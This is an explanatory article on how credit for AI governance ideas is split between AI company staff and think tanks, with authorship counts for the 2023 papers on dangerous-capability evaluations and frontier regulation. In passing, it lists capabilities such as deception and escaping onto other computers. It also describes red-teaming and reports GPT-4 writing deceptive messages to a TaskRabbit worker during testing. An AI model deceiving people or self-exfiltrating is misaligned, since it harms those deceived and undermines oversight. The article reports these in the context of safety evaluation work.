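# Joint authorship by AI company staff and think tanks, and who deserves credit for AI governance ideas

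## What it means to say that a governance idea came from outside the companies

AI governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and institutions through which people try to steer how AI is built and used. In 2023, employees of AI companies wrote some of its most influential proposals with researchers at think tanks, universities and nonprofits. Companies then adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required them. Several organisations now claim some of the credit, but their claims are hard to compare because "the idea came from us" can mean at least four different things.

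### The organisations

A developer, which people in the field also call a "lab", is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Think tanks study policy and advise the people who make it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is a London think tank that also trains people for careers in AI governance. It spent $11.9 million in 2025 and had 40 full-time staff at the end of the year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). University centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, do similar research.

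An evaluation nonprofit tests AI models and studies how to test them. The most important one here is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and announced its move to a standalone nonprofit in December 2023, so earlier documents use the older name.

Philanthropic funders pay for a good deal of this work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of GovAI's funders, and its typical grants are $200,000 to $2 million a year, according to a listing of its *Request for Proposals* in AI governance. Governments have also built some expertise of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says its purpose is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI.

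People, advice and resources move between these groups. In 2025 GovAI's researchers gave developers feedback on their safety policies, and some of that year's fellows took jobs at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it makes extensive use of free access to the companies' models.

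### The terms

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" extends the definition to models whose dangers nobody has confirmed, because many of the precautions the paper recommends have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the definition was too imprecise to write into law.

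Frontier regulation means government rules specifically for frontier AI models. Anderljung and colleagues named three building blocks for it: setting safety standards, requiring developers to register and report so that regulators can see what they are doing, and making developers comply. A supervisor with the power to punish could enforce compliance, or developers could need a licence before releasing a model.

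A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed capabilities worth testing for, including finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, deceiving people, giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, and escaping onto other computers and earning the money to keep running there. They treated whether a model is inclined to use such abilities as a separate question, which calls for a different kind of test. The developer can run the tests itself or give access to outside researchers or an independent auditor. The results inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how tightly to guard it.

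An evaluation usually combines several methods. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published under the institute's earlier name, describes automated sets of hundreds of questions that quickly assess a model, followed by long sessions in which experts on a particular threat probe it. The institute evaluated 16 models in that first year.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's written commitment that ties safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic published the first version of its policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) explains the principle as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model has biological skills that could help someone make a weapon, the company must add stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

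METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that a good policy of this kind should specify the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections that current models need, and the tests that would give early warning. The policy should also commit the developer to pausing if its protections fall behind, and give outsiders some way to check that all this happens. The commitment to pause has since become the most disputed part, and Anthropic dropped its own when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

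A developer evaluates a model and commits in advance, through its policy, to what it will do in response to the result. Regulation allows someone other than the developer to require that response.

### Four meanings of an origin claim

An origin claim, such as "This proposal came from outside the companies", is a statement that an idea began with a particular person, organisation or kind of organisation. People can check it only once they know which of the following it means.

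Saying that a governance idea came from outside the companies may be a claim about authorship. On this reading, an outside researcher is an author whose stated employer at publication is not a developer. This is the easiest version to test, since most papers list affiliations. But the test records affiliations at only one point in time, and people change jobs. METR's 2023 post thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language. By 2026 Karnofsky was leading the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog. A list of employers from either year would miss part of this history.

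It may instead mean that someone outside the companies wrote the idea down first. Dated documents can settle this in principle, but the answer depends heavily on how the idea is described. "Safeguards should grow with danger" is very old, while "a developer should stop training at a stated capability until stated protections are in place" is much newer. Someone who wants an early or late origin can usually get it by choosing the wording. It is also impossible to prove that no earlier document exists.

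A claim about development concerns who turned the idea into something others could use, by writing thresholds, sample language and test procedures, and perhaps by running a trial. The evidence is in drafts and acknowledgements, many of which are private. The gap between an idea and its usable form was already causing trouble in 2023. *On 'Responsible Scaling Policies' (RSPs)* quotes Oliver Habryka, who complained that people were conflating Anthropic's policy, the only real one at the time, with an ideal version that some ARC Evals staff had in mind. Crediting ARC Evals with that ideal is different from crediting it with the text Anthropic adopted.

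The last question is who caused companies or governments to adopt the idea. This is a causal claim and by far the hardest to establish. When one company publishes a policy and others follow, the others may be imitating it, or all of them may be responding to the same advisers or the same political pressure.

An invented case shows how widely answers about an idea's origin can differ. The idea is that somebody with the authority to stop a training run must be on duty whenever a developer trains a new model, including at night. In 2017 a doctoral student suggests it in the last paragraph of a thesis that almost nobody reads. In 2023 three think tank researchers and two employees of a developer, none of whom has seen the thesis, recommend the same thing in a paper. They don't specify what should cause the person on duty to act, so an evaluation nonprofit writes a list of alarm conditions and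 a two-page procedure. One large developer adopts the procedure after a nighttime incident of its own. Its competitors copy it, and a legislator's staff use the wording in a bill.

Did that idea come from outside the companies? By authorship it was a joint product, with a majority of outsiders. By first appearance it came from a university, although the thesis influenced nobody. The nonprofit did the development. Adoption began inside a developer, and everything that followed ran through that developer's decision. A sceptic could add that after such a night the company would have put someone on duty anyway, in which case the outsiders supplied the wording and not much else. (What an actor changed, compared with what would have happened without it, is its counterfactual credit.)

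### Some real claims

GovAI's 2025 report makes a claim of this sort in its review of the year's research: "GovAI researchers helped develop the concept of agent infrastructure". Agents here are AI systems that carry out tasks such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Agent infrastructure means shared technical systems outside the agents that govern how they deal with the world, such as a protocol that ties each agent to an identifiable user. This is a modest claim about development, since "helped" leaves room for others, and it does not say that anyone has adopted the concept. A few lines later, the report reprints the abstract of the underlying paper, whose eight authors write that they "propose the concept", which is closer to claiming that the concept first appeared there.

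Even this modest claim does not clearly establish that the concept came from outside the companies. GovAI lists the paper's authors without their employers. One of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, appears later in the same report as a speaker at a November 2025 event, by which time he was working on international policy at Anthropic. Whether the concept counts as wholly outside work therefore depends on where he and his co-authors worked in January 2025, when the paper came out.

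METR makes a larger claim about frontier safety policies. It says that it "prototyped an approach" to matching safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers "have since adopted policies built on this idea". The first half is a claim to have developed the idea. In the second, METR comes close to claiming credit for its adoption, though it says only that the policies came later and rest on the same idea. In 2023 METR shared the credit more generously. It thanked Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, for much of the content and design, and acknowledged many people who had worked on similar ideas, in effect disclaiming that the idea first appeared in its own work.

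Anthropic's claim is about adoption. It says its policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", with OpenAI and Google DeepMind following within a few months. It also says the principles behind such policies helped to inform laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Williams and Freund, writing from outside, give much the same account. They call Anthropic the first company to publish a framework of this kind, count 11 companies that have followed, and say that many of these modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

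METR and Anthropic can both be right, since METR is mainly describing who designed responsible scaling policies and Anthropic is mainly describing who made them spread. *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum page by elifland (2023), divided the credit in roughly this way, saying that ARC Evals proposed the policies and Anthropic implemented a version. The evidence so far does not separate the two organizations' influence on adoption. METR wrote in September 2023, the month of Anthropic's first policy, that it had been consulting with several parties on such policies. METR's *Published company policies* also offers example drafts, and help for any developer that wants to write a policy. A company that adopted one in the months after September 2023 could have been copying Anthropic, taking METR's advice, or both.

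### Why the answer matters

Credit for governance ideas matters partly because it can affect funding. Funders of early-stage work expect most of their grants to achieve little, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says that "what pays for the portfolio is the occasional home run". Credit for a single widely adopted idea could therefore justify years of support for the organisation that gets it. Organisations know that credit can attract funding. METR's donation page lists what its supporters have made possible, including "the first Frontier Risk Report", and GovAI's annual report tells readers how to donate. This isn't improper, but it is a reason to pay attention to the verbs organisations use when they describe their contributions. A funder mostly wants to know about an idea's development and adoption, and would do well not to accept authorship or first appearance as a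 substitute just because they are easier to document.

Where a proposal came from also affects how far to trust it. A developer's employees have a stake in which rules the developer will face, which raises the worry about regulatory capture (a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers). But they can also contribute knowledge that outsiders lack. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a developer's own researchers understand a model's design better than outsiders do and have deeper access to it. In judging how far to trust a proposal, who set the details probably matters more than who had the idea, since a rule that sounds strict can apply to nothing if its threshold is high enough.

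Where the frameworks came from also affects whether the companies are regulating themselves. The outsiders and company staff who wrote about this in 2023 did not think self-regulation would be enough. Anderljung and colleagues called it an important first step that was unlikely to give sufficient protection, and METR said it did not intend its policies as a substitute for regulation. Williams and Freund now describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. If the developers devised those frameworks, they helped design their own regulation. The laws look less like the industry's own work if METR and others devised the frameworks and the developers were the first to try them.

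A voluntary policy is still voluntary when the idea for it came from outside the company. Williams and Freund observe that under the new version Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, in effect "grading its own homework". Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without any outside body's consent, and that would have been true even if METR had written the whole policy.

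## Who wrote the main joint papers

The two main joint papers of 2023 were Shevlane and colleagues' May paper on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and Anderljung and colleagues' July paper proposing ways to regulate frontier AI. Company employees were a clear majority of the May paper's authors but a minority of the July paper's, although they seem to have done more of the work on the July paper than their numbers suggest.

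### Counting the authors

The May paper has 21 authors, 13 of whom worked at developers: ten at Google DeepMind, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, and Jack Clark at Anthropic, which he co-founded. Of the eight outside researchers, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung were at GovAI, Jess Whittlestone was at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center. The other four (Noam Kolt, Shahar Avin, Yoshua Bengio and Divya Siddarth) listed university affiliations, and Siddarth also listed the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit.

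Developers therefore employed 62% of the authors. The paper looks like a Google DeepMind paper with contributors from other organizations, and it would be wrong to describe it as outside work. The first two authors, Toby Shevlane and Sebastian Farquhar, worked at Google DeepMind, as did the last, Allan Dafoe. In many sciences, the first author does most of the work and the last supervises it. If Shevlane and colleagues followed that custom, Google DeepMind employees held both of the most important positions.

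The July paper is harder to count. It has 24 authors, six of whom plainly worked at companies: Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage at OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. Three more could go either way:

- Sara Hooker was at Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that trains language models.
- Gillian Hadfield listed three institutions in Toronto and then OpenAI.
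- Yonadav Shavit listed Harvard, but a note adds that he did the work while he was an independent contractor for OpenAI.

Leaving all three out gives 6 of 24, or 25%. Including them gives 9, or 38%. Shavit probably has the best case for inclusion, since he was under contract to a developer while he worked on the paper. Classifying authors only by their stated employer would make him an outside researcher, which shows how crude that test is. Horvitz, one of the six, is also debatable. Microsoft has an obvious stake in AI rules, but a reader who counts only the companies that were training the most capable models in 2023 might exclude him, leaving five.

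One way to avoid these decisions is to divide each author equally among the affiliations they list. Hadfield listed four, so she counts as a quarter of an OpenAI author, and the July total becomes 6.25, or 7.25 with Hooker. This isn't obviously more accurate, because the number of institutions people list is weak evidence of who pays most of their salary or whose interests they have in mind.

The outsiders on the July paper were a varied group. Four listed GovAI, about as many as the three to five authors from OpenAI. Others came from universities and think tanks, and two were lawyers at Akin Gump. No one on either paper listed a government employer.

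Seven people signed both papers: Anderljung, Avin, Ho, Kolt, Leung, Siddarth and Whittlestone. The two papers had 38 different signatories, roughly half of whom (17 to 20) had a company affiliation. Five of the eight outside researchers from May signed again in July, compared with two of the 13 developer employees. This is some evidence that outside researchers provided the continuity between the two projects, although Leung, one of the two company employees who signed both, had an unusually large role. She had helped to organise a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations in February 2023, and Shevlane and colleagues thank its participants for their insights.

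### Who did the work

Contributions to the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues were unequal, which an author count doesn't show. The paper puts one mark beside the names of Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe for a "significant contribution" that included writing, research, convening people and setting the paper's direction. Two of the three were at OpenAI. A second mark, for editing, convening, detailed input and setting direction, is beside the names of Barnhart of Google DeepMind, Whittlestone, and Anton Korinek, an economist who listed the Brookings Institution, the University of Virginia and GovAI as affiliations.

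The company share of the July paper therefore depends on how much work an author had to do to count. Company employees were three to six of the 18 authors without either mark, three of the six with a mark, and two of the three whose mark covers writing. Outsiders made up most of the authors, although most of the lead writers were OpenAI employees.

The six are listed first, in alphabetical order, and the other 18 follow, also alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't help rank the six. Anderljung's surname is therefore a large part of why the paper is known as "Anderljung and colleagues" and why readers associate it with a think tank. He did have a real claim to first place, since he was one of two corresponding authors, the people who answer questions about a paper. The other was Korinek, so readers who wrote to the group in 2023 would have reached an outside researcher.

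The marks do not show who drafted which section, or who first suggested licensing developers. The threshold for being listed among the other 18 authors was also low. Anderljung and colleagues say that all listed authors contributed "substantive ideas and/or work", but these contributions included giving detailed feedback and taking part in a workshop on a draft. Some authors may have written several pages, while others only attended the workshop.

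The best clues to who wrote the May paper are in its text. Shevlane and colleagues take their examples of early work on dangerous capability evaluations from organisations that employed some of them. ARC Evals, part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to spread and sustain themselves. OpenAI and its outside testers had checked GPT-4's skill at cyberattacks and at buying certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was building tests of manipulation, including a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Mary Phuong, the fourth author, led that project. So at least some of the company authors were building the kind of test the paper recommends, and one outside author worked at an organisation doing the same.

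### How other fields assign authorship

Many journals record contributions more precisely with CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which has 14 roles. It separates writing the original draft from reviewing and editing it, and has further roles for conceptualization, investigation, supervision and obtaining funding, but none for attending a workshop. A CRediT statement for the July paper would have split up the first mark, which combines at least four activities. It might have shown that Leung convened people while O'Keefe drafted, or the reverse. It would also have named whoever raised the money, which matters when think tanks and companies write papers together.

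CRediT describes what authors did but does not decide who qualifies as an author. For that, many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which requires every author to have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data and analysis. Each author must also have drafted the text or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work. People who did less go in the acknowledgements.

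Under the medical rules, an unknown number of the July paper's 18 other authors would have moved to the acknowledgements. If all 18 had moved, six authors would have remained, three from companies and three from outside. The looser standard made the paper look more like the work of outsiders than a strict one would have. That may not have been the aim. A white paper on regulation benefits from showing that many kinds of people took part, and the authors were open about the rule they used.

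### What signing meant

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that, because the group was so large, authorship did not mean that an author endorsed every claim in the paper or that the author's organisation endorsed any of them. This is much looser than the medical standard, under which each author approves the final text.

Because of the statement, nobody can cite the July paper as proof that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft supported licensing for frontier models, even though people from all three signed it. Nor can anyone cite it as proof that Kolt or Hooker did. The group can share credit for the paper, but crediting anyone with a particular proposal requires other evidence. The authors also wrote that it was "not our role" to decide exactly what the rules should cover, and that the decision needed input from a wider range of people.

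The disclaimer benefited the companies because their employees could help shape a proposal for regulation while the companies remained free to oppose it. Outside researchers also benefited because they could work with people who understood the technology without needing approval from a corporate policy department.

In the May paper's acknowledgements, Shevlane and colleagues name 22 people who gave comments, four of whom signed the July paper (Barnhart, Brundage, Horvitz and Jonas Schuett of GovAI). Anderljung and colleagues name 35 people in the July paper's acknowledgements, including four who signed the May paper (Clark, Dafoe, Garfinkel and Shevlane). Of the 21 May authors, 11 either signed the July paper or gave feedback on it. No Anthropic employee signed the July paper, but Clark, one of the company's founders, at least commented on it.

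The 35 also include Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who by 2026 was writing Anthropic's reports on how far AI had taken over AI research. Acknowledgments like these are weak evidence of influence, because they don't show what someone suggested or whether the authors accepted it. They are better evidence of who knew about a proposal before the public did.

### Where the authors worked before and after

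Several of these authors have worked for more than one type of organization. Leung worked at GovAI, a think tank, before she joined OpenAI. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute, according to GovAI, which hosted a talk by her that month.

Dafoe founded GovAI and then went to DeepMind. Christiano went the other way, from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. Korinek had no company affiliation when he signed the July 2023 paper, but in September 2026 he listed the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Kokotajlo has left OpenAI, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a report he co-wrote.

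Other authors stayed put. GovAI's report for 2025 has Garfinkel as its executive director and Anderljung still on its staff. Schuett, who now uses the name Jonas Freund, was leading its risk management team. (He is the Freund of Williams and Freund. Their account of how Anthropic's policy spread came from outside the companies, but one of its two authors had signed the July paper alongside employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.)

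The table shows how the totals change when authors who moved are counted under an earlier or later employer and everyone else keeps their 2023 affiliation. The July column has ranges because some authors' company ties are arguable. Korinek, in the last row, is one of them because he has kept his university post.

| Sorted by | Shevlane and colleagues, company authors out of 21 | Anderljung and colleagues, company authors out of 24 | Who changes sides |
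|---|---|---|---|
| Employer at publication | 13 | 6 to 9 | Nobody |
| Earlier employer | 12 | 5 to 8 | Dafoe and Leung leave the company column, Christiano joins it |
| Later employer | 11 | 5 to 9 | Leung and Kokotajlo leave, Korinek joins |

The totals change less than individual affiliations do. In every row, companies still account for most of the names on the May paper and a minority of those on the July paper. Other authors have changed jobs too, so a complete recount would need a dated career history for all 38 people and would probably give different numbers again.

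Reclassifying one author matters more among the lead writers. Sorting by earlier employer makes Leung a think tank researcher and leaves O'Keefe as the only company employee among the three authors with the writing mark. The claim that "OpenAI employees wrote most of it" would then become "people from GovAI wrote most of it".

An author's employer at publication is still the best single guide to possible conflicts of interest, because that employer could reward or punish the author for what the paper recommended. An earlier employer is more useful for tracing where the author picked up an idea. A later employer is the least informative of the three. Korinek's present role at Anthropic cannot have influenced what he wrote in 2023 unless he was already hoping for the job, which is unlikely.

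Researchers who left GovAI's one-year visiting programme in 2025 went to the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft, so a paper by three former colleagues could easily count as a joint one.

### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent joint paper with a very different author list. It examines what could happen as AI systems take over AI research and development. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. Three of its 22 authors clearly work at companies: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Clark at Anthropic and Horvitz at Microsoft. Korinek, who has two affiliations, brings the total to four.

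Dawn Song is the fifth author with a position at an AI company, though the paper lists only her affiliation with the University of California, Berkeley. Meta had appointed her vice president of AI research by June 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*. She was still a professor at Berkeley, according to TechRadar's *Pour la nouvelle patronne de la recherche en IA chez Meta*, so the listed affiliation was accurate but incomplete. Korinek, on the same paper, listed both his university and his company.

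The company share is therefore 14% to 23%, compared with 62% in May 2023 and 25% to 38% in July 2023. Three papers are too few to show that companies are withdrawing from joint work, and these three had different purposes. Geoffrey Hinton, who listed the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute as his affiliations, used to work at Google, as Olson (2026) noted in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Including him, at least six authors have worked for a company with a stake in AI.

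Four of the 22 had signed one of the 2023 papers: Bengio and Clark in May, and Horvitz and Korinek in July. Anderljung and colleagues thanked Girish Sastry, now at an organisation called Guidelight, among others.

The paper's argument shows more clearly what each side contributed. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends largely on what they call the returns to research effort, *r*, which measures how much extra progress comes from adding research labour relative to how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and each software improvement adds proportionally to the available research labour, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, continues at the same rate when it equals 1, and fades when it is below 1.

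They rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for a value of *r*. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures and calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and AI progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today. The estimate is fragile because in two of the three areas the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1, where there would be no explosion. Ho and Whitfill also had to approximate research labour by counting how many different people had published papers in each area, so problems with author lists affect this calculation too.

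None of that required inside information. The company figures in the main argument come from published documents, including a report by Favaro and Clark, the source for Anthropic's claim that AI's share of its approved code had passed 80%. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of *r* would need data on how companies divide their research spending between people and computing power, and that much of the evidence governments need exists only inside the companies. They want governments to require companies to report that evidence. Clark and Pachocki were therefore calling for disclosure by their own employers, but nothing in the paper suggests that they disclosed anything new themselves.

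The policy references are mostly to earlier work by the outside authors. For example, the recommendation on reporting cites a March 2026 paper on measuring the automation of AI research, which Alan Chan of GovAI and Hilary Greaves of Oxford, both among the 22, wrote with three others. This suggests that outsiders supplied much of the policy and companies supplied much of the evidence that the problem was real. The citations don't prove this, since people can contribute ideas to a paper that doesn't cite their work.

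The 2026 paper's authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. The Greek outlet InfoCom says the same specifically of Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Like the 2023 disclaimer, this separates the authors from their employers. But the 2023 authors had also explicitly kept the right to disagree with parts of their own paper, and writing in a personal capacity does not separate authors from the argument in that way. A reader can reasonably take the 2026 paper as Pachocki's view, though not as OpenAI's.

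In practice, the separation from employers did not last long. Olson, writing for Axios on the day the paper came out, introduced it as a warning from researchers and policy leaders "including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft". He mentioned OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic by job title. Hinton was the only author he named, and he did not mention Chan and Christoph Winter, the first two authors. Company authors were at most 23% of the list but got most of the attention, which was presumably one reason to invite them. As a result, people who learned of the paper from the news could easily remember it as a proposal from the companies.

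Two outside organisations also have a claim to the paper. Stan attributes it to the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, where Winter and the last author, Sören Mindermann, work. GovAI, Chan's employer, has its own page for it, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The author list there gives the first 11 names in order, skips six people, names Sam Manning, who is GovAI's other author, and ends with "et al." The shortened list makes GovAI's part easier to see than the full one does, though there is nothing wrong with an organisation naming its own staff.

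When one paper cites another, the reference doesn't give the authors' employers. Chan and colleagues cite *Frontier AI auditing*, a February 2026 paper on independent checks of AI companies, and list all 48 authors without their affiliations. Six of the 48 had signed at least one of the 2023 papers: Anderljung, Bengio, Brundage, Freund, O'Keefe and Robert Trager. Brundage and O'Keefe had signed in 2023 as OpenAI employees. A reader who knows only those earlier affiliations could mistake them for company authors in 2026, and would need to check where they worked that February before counting the paper as a joint one.

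## Where the ideas had appeared before the 2023 papers

Most of the 2023 papers' proposals had appeared earlier. Lawyers and academics had suggested certifying AI, testing it for danger and having outsiders inspect it. Companies tend to appear later in the record, once an idea has become specific enough to apply to a model like GPT-4.

### Licensing and registration

Governments have long used licences to control dangerous activities. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where a company needs a licence to operate and must report regularly to the government. They suggested two kinds of licence for frontier AI. One, for releasing a model widely, would work like drug approval, with the developer having to show before release that it had met safety standards.

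A licence to develop a model has fewer precedents. One is the special certificate that experimental aircraft in the US need before anyone can test them. Another is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the US government, secure them against bad actors and submit to inspections.

In *Liability for Distributed AI*, Karnow (1996) compared a registry for AI with traditional insurance. Karnow, a former federal prosecutor and partner in a San Francisco law firm, turned to the registry after considering how both people and programs might escape liability for what intelligent software did. The comparison with insurance suggests that he cared at least as much about who would pay for damage as about preventing it, so his registry only loosely resembles the registration of frontier developers that Anderljung and colleagues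 proposed.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) is a much closer precedent. In it, Scherer, a lawyer at a private firm, proposed a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. A company that wanted a certificate would test its system and send the agency the results and the complete source code, and the agency's specialists would then run their own tests.

Certification would be voluntary, but if an uncertified system hurt someone, everyone involved in developing, selling or operating it would be strictly liable, so the victim could collect damages without showing that anyone had been careless. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence. Scherer called this a middle course and described a stricter alternative in which nobody could sell an AI system without approval, as with drugs. He thought this might be necessary if AI "truly poses a catastrophic risk".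 The stricter alternative is close to the deployment licence of 2023, which Anderljung and colleagues also wanted to reserve for cases where the potential harm was very large.

The agency Scherer proposed would have written rules to contain tests of uncertified systems, and he suggested that these might forbid testing on networked computers or on systems above a certain computational threshold. Anderljung and colleagues used computing power for a different purpose, as a first way to identify which models the rules should cover, and mentioned an estimate of 10^26 operations for a training run larger than any before it.

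The main addition in 2023 was a licence to develop a model. Scherer's certificates were for systems that a company planned to sell, and he wanted to exempt properly contained testing from strict liability. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a licence at the point of release could come too late, because someone might steal the model first or the developer might already be using it internally. They drew part of their case from a joint paper, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, which Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had published in August 2021. They cited it for the point that overseeing development would keep a regulator informed enough to update its rules.

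Technology executives had called for regulation before Scherer's article came out, though in much vaguer terms. He quotes Elon Musk, who said in October 2014 that he was increasingly inclined to think there should be "some regulatory oversight" of AI. Scherer also cites a Slate piece from the month before, in which John Frank Weaver called for legislation on AI "early and often".

By the 2020s the idea was familiar enough for pollsters to ask about it. In a January 2022 US poll, 52% of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. Then, in the spring of 2023, several prominent people and companies took up licensing within a few weeks of each other:

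- On 19 April Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, told a congressional hearing on military AI that "we need a licensing regime".
- On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of licensing at a Senate hearing on rules for AI.
- The same month Microsoft published *Governing AI*, which Anderljung and colleagues cite alongside the two hearings in their discussion of licences.

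Matheny made the case for licensing to Congress 27 days before Altman testified, so Altman's testimony doesn't show that licensing was a company idea. It is hard to tell from the dates who influenced whom. The July paper came out less than two months after Altman testified, and two of its three lead writers worked for him. They could have shaped his testimony, he could have shaped their draft, or all of them could have been repeating a view already common at OpenAI.

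The earliest known source for licensing or registering AI therefore came from outside the AI companies, whether the standard is Karnow's registry or Scherer's certificates. This conclusion is fairly safe, because any older document would probably also be by a lawyer or academic. Although Microsoft existed when Karnow was writing, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not. But the result is less impressive because any idea older than those three companies must have come from outside them, and it does not show who revived the idea in 2023.

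There is little sign that these early proposals led to the later ones. In their passage on licensing, Anderljung and colleagues cite government agencies, hearings and polls, but not Karnow or Scherer. A post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies did discuss Scherer's article before it was published. Scherer also thanks Luke Muehlhauser for comments on drafts, and Anderljung and colleagues thank him for feedback on theirs. Muehlhauser could have passed the idea on, but two acknowledgements seven years apart are weak evidence that he did.

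The legal scholar Scherer complained in 2016 that there was very little legal scholarship on how to regulate AI. Arbel, Tokson and Lin wrote in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computer scientists and technologists had dominated the debate about regulating AI as a technology, and that legal scholarship had so far offered little to it. If they are right, the first people to write the idea down contributed little to its success.

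### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Who first proposed testing AI depends more on how the idea is worded. If the idea is that someone should test AI for safety before it goes on sale, Scherer had it in 2016, and regulators had applied the same idea to other products long before. Shevlane and colleagues compare their proposal to the way governments assess new food, drugs, airliners and cars.

Scherer had also suggested standards that resemble part of the May 2023 paper. He wanted the agency to consider a system's risk of causing physical harm, whether its goals were aligned with human interests and whether people could control it. Shevlane and colleagues similarly separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. Their problem was harder in one respect, because a general-purpose model can acquire dangerous abilities that its developer never sought, and testers have to search for them.

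Deciding what to search for was partly a joint effort. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, has 26 authors. Among them, first author Miles Brundage was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, while Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were at OpenAI. Shevlane and colleagues cite the report on the danger that people could deliberately misuse AI, for example in disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks or terrorism, and include these threats in their own list of dangerous capabilities.

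The testing methods came largely from developers. Red-teaming, a term borrowed from military and security work, means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. When Anderljung and colleagues describe how people were testing for dangerous capabilities in 2023, they cite four works on red-teaming and similar techniques:

- *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a joint paper from April 2020.
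- A February 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, who used one language model to attack another.
- A 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic on using red-teaming to reduce harm.
- A March 2023 paper by Heidy Khlaaf on assessing risks, published by the security company Trail of Bits.

Red-teaming can test for anything from insults to instructions for making weapons, so these works do not establish where the narrower idea of a dangerous capability evaluation began. The clearest early examples date from March 2023, when OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 (a document describing a model's risks and testing) and ARC Evals published an update on its tests.

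While evaluating GPT-4, ARC Evals used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cite this as an example of how a test can affect people outside the laboratory.

The earliest known source for this narrower idea is therefore joint work by ARC Evals, which ran its own tests, and OpenAI, which provided a model that almost nobody else could use yet. OpenAI also contributed a principle that reappears in the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues argue there that a model's ability should count as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, for example, a model that repeats them adds little risk. They say OpenAI had used this approach in GPT-4's system card.

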